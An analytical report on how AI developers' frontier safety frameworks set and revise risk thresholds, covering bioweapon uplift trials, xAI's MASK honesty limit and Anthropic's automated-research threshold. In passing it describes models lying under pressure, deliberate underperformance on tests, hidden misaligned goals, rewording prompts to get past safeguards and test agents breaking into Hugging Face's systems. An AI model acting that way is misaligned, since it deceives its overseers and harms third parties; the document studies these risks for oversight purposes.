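Google DeepMind, unlike people who work on detectors, uses "alert threshold" to mean a test result or other warning sign suggesting that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. In 2025, for example, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. After an alert, the company investigates how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. If the model is far from that level, the response may include changing the alert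 threshold. This is reasonable after a false alarm, but a company under pressure to release a model could do the same to get rid of an inconvenient alert.

Google DeepMind takes the base rate into account when it judges whether its safeguards are strong enough. It considers how often people have tried to misuse models with similar abilities, and asks for stronger safeguards if attempts seem common. It also considers how large the release is, and whether equally capable models are already available with weaker protection. All of these affect the expected harm, but the company doesn't say how it combines them.

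*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the new version of the framework an improvement, particularly because of the tracked levels, but objects that it still relies on internal judgement and gives outsiders little way to hold the company to account.

### xAI's numeric limits

xAI, which makes the Grok models, set the most explicit numbers. Its framework, last updated on 30 December 2025, required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test before release (xAI, 2025). The model also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares what a model states when asked neutrally with what it states under pressure to lie.

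Both are limits on test scores. The first caps the share of restricted questions the model answers at 5%, like a minimum sensitivity of 95%, regardless of how many people ask them. If 1 in 1 million of 100 million daily conversations contained a restricted question, a model exactly at the limit would answer five a day. At 1 in 100 million, it would answer one every 20 days. The limit also applies to single questions, but an attacker can reword a question and try again. If each of 20 rewordings has an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, the attacker has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

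The honesty limit is harder to defend. xAI used it for the risk that people lose control of an AI system, reasoning that a model inclined to deceive would make this more likely. But a model that lied in 49% of the pressured cases would have passed, and nobody has shown that 50% separates safe models from unsafe ones. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls both limits nearly meaningless. It also points out that xAI excused the MASK result of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, because few people would use it as a general assistant. The limit as written had no such exception, and an outsider could at least notice this because the limit was numeric.

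xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) reports much better results on ordinary requests. The model answered almost no harmful requests in chat, and 1–2% when users tried to get around its safeguards. On AgentHarm, a test in which models carry out harmful tasks using software tools, the violation rate was 30%. This did not breach the 1-in-20 limit, which covered only questions about biology and chemistry. A company can meet a narrow numeric limit while doing badly on a closely related test.

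Neither limit is in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI (2026) promises to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, use risk tiers and include a safety margin, but gives no figures for any of these. The new process is broader than the old one and could lead to better decisions, but outsiders can no longer check a release against a published number.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

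Anthropic's policy, as revised in February 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and one for automated AI research. A model crosses the first weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The second covers new kinds of weapon and more capable attackers, such as a team of experts with moderate resources. Anthropic uses COVID-19 as its yardstick for the damage such weapons could do.

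COVID-19 killed at least seven million people, so the second threshold concerns far more deaths than OpenAI's "thousands". The comparison to COVID-19 indicates the scale of harm but sets no limit on the number of deaths or their probability. A model that gave each of 100 expert teams a 1 in 1 million chance of causing such a pandemic would be much less dangerous than one that gave each team a 1 in 100 chance. Anthropic has to decide which of these counts as "significant" help.

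| Company and date of framework | Main numbers | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Severity of harm |
| | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Capability, through the speed of research |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | None in its capability levels | – |
| xAI, December 2025 | Under 1 in 20 restricted questions, under 1 in 2 on MASK | Test scores |
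| xAI, June 2026 | Neither earlier limit, and no replacement | – |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | COVID-19 as a comparison | Severity of harm |

### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Companies also use numbers to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold described in words. In an important example, Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial to find out how much the models would help someone plan to acquire biological weapons.

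Participants had up to two days to write a plan. One group could use only the internet. The other groups could also use one of the two Claude models, with its safeguards removed so that refusals would not hide what it could do. Graders scored the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
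| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic's risk modelling had suggested that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk. Opus 4 produced about half that improvement. Anthropic still concluded that it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people who had basic training, as it had for earlier models. It released Opus 4 with its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which included filters for dangerous biology questions and better security against theft of the model. Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary protections.

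The decision was sensible, partly because the ratio is so uncertain. The ratio would be 1.3 if the Opus 4 group's true average was at the bottom of its margin of error and the internet group's was at the top. If the positions were reversed, it would be 6.3, well above five.

In this trial, no model could have exceeded a limit of five, however dangerous it was. The internet group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have produced a ratio of only four. A ratio above five would have been possible only if the internet group had scored below 20%. Before setting a limit of this kind, a company should check that a dangerous model could exceed it.

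Plan scores are also hard to convert into the chance of an attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the attacker must get every one right. If a model raises the chance of success at each step from 80% to 90%, the chance of completing all ten more than triples, from 11% to 35%. But if one step is laboratory work that the attacker has a 1% chance of getting right, and the model can't help with it, the overall chance stays below 1% however good the plan is.

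### Later trials

Two larger studies from 2026 show how much the measured benefit depends on the task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices do real laboratory work that modelled the steps for producing a virus. About half could use language models, and the rest could use only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet-only group.

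Those percentages amount to about four people and five people, so the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. That range makes a fivefold improvement in laboratory work look unlikely for the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

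Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Novices answered difficult biology questions at a computer, and those with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.6 to 6.9).

The results are compatible because language models can supply knowledge more easily than manual skill. A company that relied only on written tests would probably overestimate the danger from novices, at least with the models of that time. If it relied only on the laboratory trial, it might underestimate the danger from trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and may lack only the knowledge. Newer models may also help more with laboratory work, and because a trial takes months to run and publish, the leading companies will have replaced the models it tested by the time the results appear.

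### Safety margins

Because tests are uncertain and models improve between them, companies try to act before they are certain a model is dangerous. One way is to set the trigger below the dangerous level, with a buffer that depends on how quickly models improve. If an ability doubles every four months and a company tests for it every six months, the ability can grow 2.8-fold between tests, so the company needs an alert at about 35% of the dangerous level. If progress speeds up to a doubling every three months, the alert must be set at 25%. Google DeepMind allows for more frequent tests or different alert thresholds if faster progress makes its buffer too small.

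OpenAI adds another safety margin by making its tests pessimistic. It tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, and gives them the best available tools. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because outsiders may later find better ways to use the model. If a model seems to be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI may base its decision on a high estimate of the model's real ability.

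A company can also treat a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out. Anthropic did this with Opus 4. OpenAI did the same with Astra on 7 August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early tests could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI tightened security and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Twenty-five days later, after more tests, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model with weaker protection.

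Early alarms will sometimes be wrong, and false alarms can delay training and use up computing power. OpenAI's measures give some idea of the scale. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI took many of these measures partly because of a separate incident, in which AI agents under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

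Unnecessary safeguards also burden users. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). It had warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. For a model that had not crossed the threshold, these interruptions would have added very little safety. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's classifiers, a company with 100 million conversations a day would wrongly refuse about 50,000 a day while the unnecessary safeguards stayed in place.

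The cost-ratio rule also applies to capability thresholds. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. A false alarm means adding unnecessary safeguards, and a miss means extra harm because safeguards were left out. A company that adds safeguards whenever *p* is above 5% is treating a miss as at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If it waits until *p* is above 50%, it is treating them as equally bad, which is hard to believe for biological weapons.

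"Cannot rule out" isn't a fixed standard, though it sounds stricter than either. Hardly anything can be ruled out completely, so in practice the phrase means that *p* is above some level the company hasn't stated. Two companies could both use it while one acts at 1% and the other at 30%. If a company published a rough probability with each decision, outsiders could see how cautious it was. They could also compare its estimates with what later tests found, as they now can for Astra.

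Safety margins can multiply without a company noticing. Suppose a company doubles its estimate of a model's ability to allow for better tools, halves the trigger score to allow for growth, and then doubles the margin again because it can't rule out an error. It would then act at an eighth of the level it considers dangerous. An eightfold margin may be right for pandemic risk, but the company should know it has chosen one that large. Google DeepMind's tracked levels offer a cheaper compromise because they let a company add modest safeguards early and save the expensive ones for models closer to the critical level.

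### How outsiders score the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta did best with 22%, for describing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. OpenAI scored 16% and xAI 13%. No company combined a severity with a probability, and none explained how it had decided what was acceptable. OpenAI received a little credit for putting numbers on severe harm, but it did not say what chance of that harm it would accept.

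Stelling and colleagues also looked for measurable standards for safeguards, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them may succeed, and report that no company had one. This seems unfair to xAI, whose limit of answering 1 in 20 restricted questions was a similar, though lenient, standard.

The low scores don't prove that the companies manage risk badly. The researchers scored only the published frameworks, so the scores don't reflect a company's private practices or whether it keeps its promises. They also checked only whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good, so a company could earn credit for a precise threshold that was far too high. SaferAI had also designed the underlying standard and helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework.

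Some of the scores are also out of date, because Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 and Google DeepMind and xAI have published new versions of their frameworks since the scoring. But the main finding still holds for the frameworks described here, and xAI has moved further from numeric limits.

A company could have scored 54% overall by copying the best existing practice on each criterion, and only 39% on the part of the assessment that includes risk tolerance. Companies can therefore improve their governance by learning from each other, but none of them sets a good example on acceptable risk.

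### The companies' case for qualitative thresholds

Companies have reasonable arguments for describing thresholds in words. Google DeepMind argues that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, so they don't needlessly hold back innovation. Even while it had numeric limits, xAI similarly argued that people use AI models for too many purposes to foresee them all, and that nobody can specify exactly how humans might lose control of AI.

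Test scores also go out of date quickly. If OpenAI had defined its Critical level as a score of 95% on ExploitBench, a model that had merely seen the answers in training could have triggered it, while a model that was dangerous in a way the test didn't cover could have stayed below it. A description such as "without human intervention" still applies after a test becomes useless, and lets a company use better evidence as it becomes available.

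These are good arguments against letting a single test score decide whether to release a model, but much weaker arguments against stating how much risk is acceptable. A company can decide to accept no more than, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of contributing to 1,000 deaths, even if its estimate of the actual chance is very rough and it is therefore unsure whether it has met that limit.

A company may also keep its risk tolerance vague because any honest number above zero would look bad in a newspaper or a courtroom. That worry is understandable, but the vagueness leaves the people who bear the risk unable to judge whether "sufficiently minimize" means a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1 million.

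## What happens when a company nears its own threshold?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its capability threshold for automated AI research. In February it had rated the risk from such research as very low. Between those dates, it reworded the threshold twice, and METR staff spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic considers this threshold important because faster AI research could quickly lead to all the other dangerous abilities, including help with weapons.

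### Two ways to meet the threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation.

To meet the threshold by acceleration, Anthropic must observe or expect double the usual rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

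A doubled rate means two years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, which gives 9-fold progress. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, so the doubled rate is 81-fold a year, not 18-fold. If yearly progress used to be $G_0$-fold and is now $G$-fold, the acceleration is

$$a = \frac{\ln G}{\ln G_0}$$

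and the threshold is at *a* = 2.

Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the overall pace of AI progress. Suppose algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and computing power also grows 3-fold, so total progress is 9-fold. If AI doubles the pace of work on algorithms, they become 9 times as efficient in a year, and total progress rises to 27-fold, which equals only 1.5 years of progress at the old pace. Two years' worth would be 81-fold. To reach that in one year without faster growth in computing power, researchers would have to improve algorithms 27-fold, which used to take three years.

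### Measuring a doubling

Anthropic first needs a baseline, the rate of progress without significant help from AI. It uses both the rate it would expect without that help and the fastest rate it has seen without it over at least three model generations. Nobody can observe the expected rate, because AI now helps with most of the work.

METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If AI tools had already sped up progress by 10% in that period, a measured acceleration of 1.9 would really be about 2.1, which is past the threshold. The measurement could also be too high. Anthropic was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up came mostly from causes other than AI, so the fastest rate without AI may be higher than the average for the period.

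The next problem is fitting a trend to a few models. METR used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The last column of the table shows METR's estimates converted into yearly progress in Anthropic's 9-fold example.

| Analysis | Acceleration | Yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 27-fold to 470-fold |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11-fold to 590-fold |
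| With other developers' models included | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |

The threshold is well inside the confidence interval, so we can't tell from these data whether Anthropic has crossed it. Better tests would help, but models are becoming too capable for the existing ones, which can make progress look slower than it is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest review of public models, also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

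Outsiders have less evidence than Anthropic because they see only the models it releases. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Finally, Anthropic has to work out how much of the acceleration comes from automation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If that is right and the total pace is 1.9 times the baseline, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. Anthropic could still meet its threshold, because automation only has to account for a substantial part of the doubling.

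### February to November 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only this evidence. It agreed because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields.

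METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. This was a good criticism, because Anthropic met its threshold in November through acceleration.

In August, Anthropic published a second risk report, covering its models as of 15 July. According to an article on the investing site Webull, the company reported that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not doubled the pace. Anthropic said it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

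METR, which read an unredacted version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July. By METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold (Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026)). In the 9-fold example, an acceleration of 1.97 means 76-fold progress a year instead of 81-fold, a much smaller gap than the uncertainty in the estimate.

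Suppose Anthropic had estimated a 40% chance that it had crossed its threshold. If it considered a miss more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, then under the cost-ratio rule it should have acted as though it had crossed.

Anthropic's position changed quickly in the autumn, while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus with the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

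| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration before |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

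The last two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the pace of Anthropic's research. Anthropic has good reason to use forecasts, because benchmark trends and OpenAI's measure of research speed both show a change only after it has happened.

Outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. METR saw forecasts for a future model during its 11 weeks at the company but could not publish them. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, so readers have an independent opinion but little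 of the evidence behind it.

### What the determination triggered

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to pause. OpenAI, by contrast, paused some work on Astra when it could not rule out its Critical level for cyberattacks.

Anthropic's policy instead lists measures the company plans to have in place, some of which it had already begun or finished. It had launched ambitious security research by April, according to Anthropic (2026), and on 6 October it completed a system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). Its goal was for the system to match or beat the combined efforts of outside testers. It also plans to log all critical AI development, have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and test its models systematically for hidden goals. In the 10 November filing, it said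 it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's requirement for full outside review now applies. The company must get one when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. A highly capable model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In November, Anthropic judged that the company had met that threshold through its expected pace of progress, but that its newest released model had not. It could therefore argue that the rule does not yet apply to any released model. Anthropic has been getting outside reviews anyway, but it would be harder to drop them if a rule explicitly required them.

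Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry at this threshold. A developer should be able to make a strong argument that its models would not significantly help even a state-backed team or an employee with full access cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard on its own.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. This limited absolute risk, the risk that remains after a company has applied its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment. The company can now justify going ahead partly by marginal risk, which is how much its models add to the danger from everyone else's models.

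Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

This argument is stronger for some harms than for others. Suppose five companies each run an independent 2% risk per year of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 9.6%. If one stops, the total falls to about 7.8%, which is a real improvement even if the others continue. These assumptions are reasonable when the danger is a model going wrong inside the company that built it. But if the danger is an attacker who could use any of the five models, removing one may make almost no difference.

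Each of the five companies could also make the same argument, that the other four would carry on without it, and the total would stay at 9.6%.

Anthropic limits how it uses marginal risk. It must still report the absolute risk and acknowledge when it is significant. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't yet show that the risk is contained. If all its close competitors can show they have contained the risk, it promises to delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor, the situation that prompted the change.

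*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't sufficiently assure safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility and argued that it can do more to raise the whole industry's standards if it stays at the frontier.

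Calvin has a point, because the new promises are weakest when competitors are reckless, which is also when total risk is likely to be highest. But the old promise was weaker than it sounded. Anthropic never gave a probability for "acceptable" risk, so outsiders could not have checked whether it was keeping that promise.

### From "very low" to "low"

The risk reports don't give such a probability either. When Anthropic introduced them in February, it said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but they give their overall ratings in words. For misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developers did not intend, the ratings have changed as follows.

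| Models assessed | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|
| Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Models covered by the August 2026 report | Low |

The first rating comes from a trial report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025). For Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen but kept the rating at "very low". Suppose the four risks were 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.9% and 1.1%, and "low" began at 1%. The rating would have changed when the risk rose from 0.9% to 1.1%, but not when it rose from 0.4% to 0.9%, an increase more than twice as large.

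Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August splits misalignment into several kinds and judges each part of the risk separately. For each kind, the reasoning roughly amounts to

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{misaligned}) \times \text{harm if nothing stops it} \times \text{share not prevented}$$

The report combines the first two parts as "expected harm" for some kinds of misalignment.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
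|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Splitting the risk into parts improves on a single overall rating because a critic can accept that hidden misalignment is very unlikely and still question whether the safeguards would stop it. Describing likelihood in words also avoids false precision, and people who disagree about a figure may still agree on what to do.

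But readers can't multiply verbal estimates to get an overall risk without first choosing numbers for them. In the last row of the table, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards would prevent three-quarters of catastrophes. Another might read them as 10% and half. If a model of this kind would always attempt a catastrophe, the first reader gets a risk of 0.25% and the second gets 5%, which is 20 times higher, even though both agree with everything Anthropic wrote.

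Describing the risk in words also hides how Anthropic combines its evidence. Anthropic calls pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" on the basis of four arguments, which draw on earlier models, adversarially designed training, the training of the current models and tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone makes it only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose the odds start even, two of the arguments each cut them by a factor of five, and the other two each cut them by a factor of two. If the arguments are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to about 1%. If they would all miss the same well-hidden problem, it might fall only to about 17%. If Anthropic used numbers, it would have to choose between these calculations or explain why the answer lies between them.

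Outside review has only partly made up for this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Accounts differ on whether the rating for automated research changed in August. rud.is describes it as staying at "low", while METR's review gives the February rating as "very low".

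Anthropic could keep its verbal risk ratings and attach a probability range to each, as the UN's climate panel does when it defines "very unlikely" as at most 10%. The ranges would be wide, but readers could compare ratings across reports and check them against a limit.

### Rewriting the threshold

A company that finds a threshold inconvenient can change its definition. Anthropic has defined its threshold for AI research in several ways since introducing it in October 2024.

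| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Split the threshold in two: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Replaced both with a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Excluded cases in which overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI |

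The February change, which removed the entry-level threshold, looks the most suspicious. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and subjective. In Anthropic's defence, the old threshold mainly required it to explain how it was controlling the risk of misalignment. The company had already started publishing such explanations for its most capable models, and its new policy has a separate threshold for models that could carry out sabotage.

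The April change also made the threshold harder to meet for anyone who had read it as doubled productivity. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is plausible because the February wording referred to compressing AI progress. But some readers had found that wording ambiguous.

The July change fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect when AI research starts to speed itself up. Suppose progress would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year without AI, and AI keeps it at 9-fold. AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before, and there is little reason to expect it to accelerate. Still, such a company would depend heavily on AI for its research, so it would face some of the dangers that the planned logging and monitoring are meant to control. It could reasonably want those safeguards before progress accelerates.

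Not every change has made a threshold harder to meet. In May, Anthropic reworded its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It lowered the required damage from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level, which makes the threshold easier to meet. But a model must now be able to stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists, rather than just help a team significantly, which probably makes the threshold harder to meet.

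The July wording for AI research also counts progress that Anthropic expects, and the company met the threshold in November on that basis. If Anthropic had wanted only to avoid meeting the threshold, it could have required proof from a released model. Its decision to count expected progress is the best evidence that it was not simply changing the threshold to avoid meeting it.

Some thresholds for a new technology will be badly set, and keeping a bad one can waste effort or miss the real danger. The US nuclear regulator, for example, had good reason to drop its benchmark for large releases. When Anthropic changes its policy, it publishes its reasons and marks the changes in the text. But no outsider can block a change, because the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose it and the company's board approves it after consulting the trust.

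A company that rewords its threshold could make the change easier to trust by judging its models under both wordings for a year and publishing both results. The July baseline includes the fastest progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, which may be faster than the 2018–2024 progress in the February wording. A faster baseline could have delayed a finding that a model had crossed the threshold, while the use of forecasts could have brought that finding forward. Anthropic has not published a result under the February wording, so outsiders can't tell which effect was larger.
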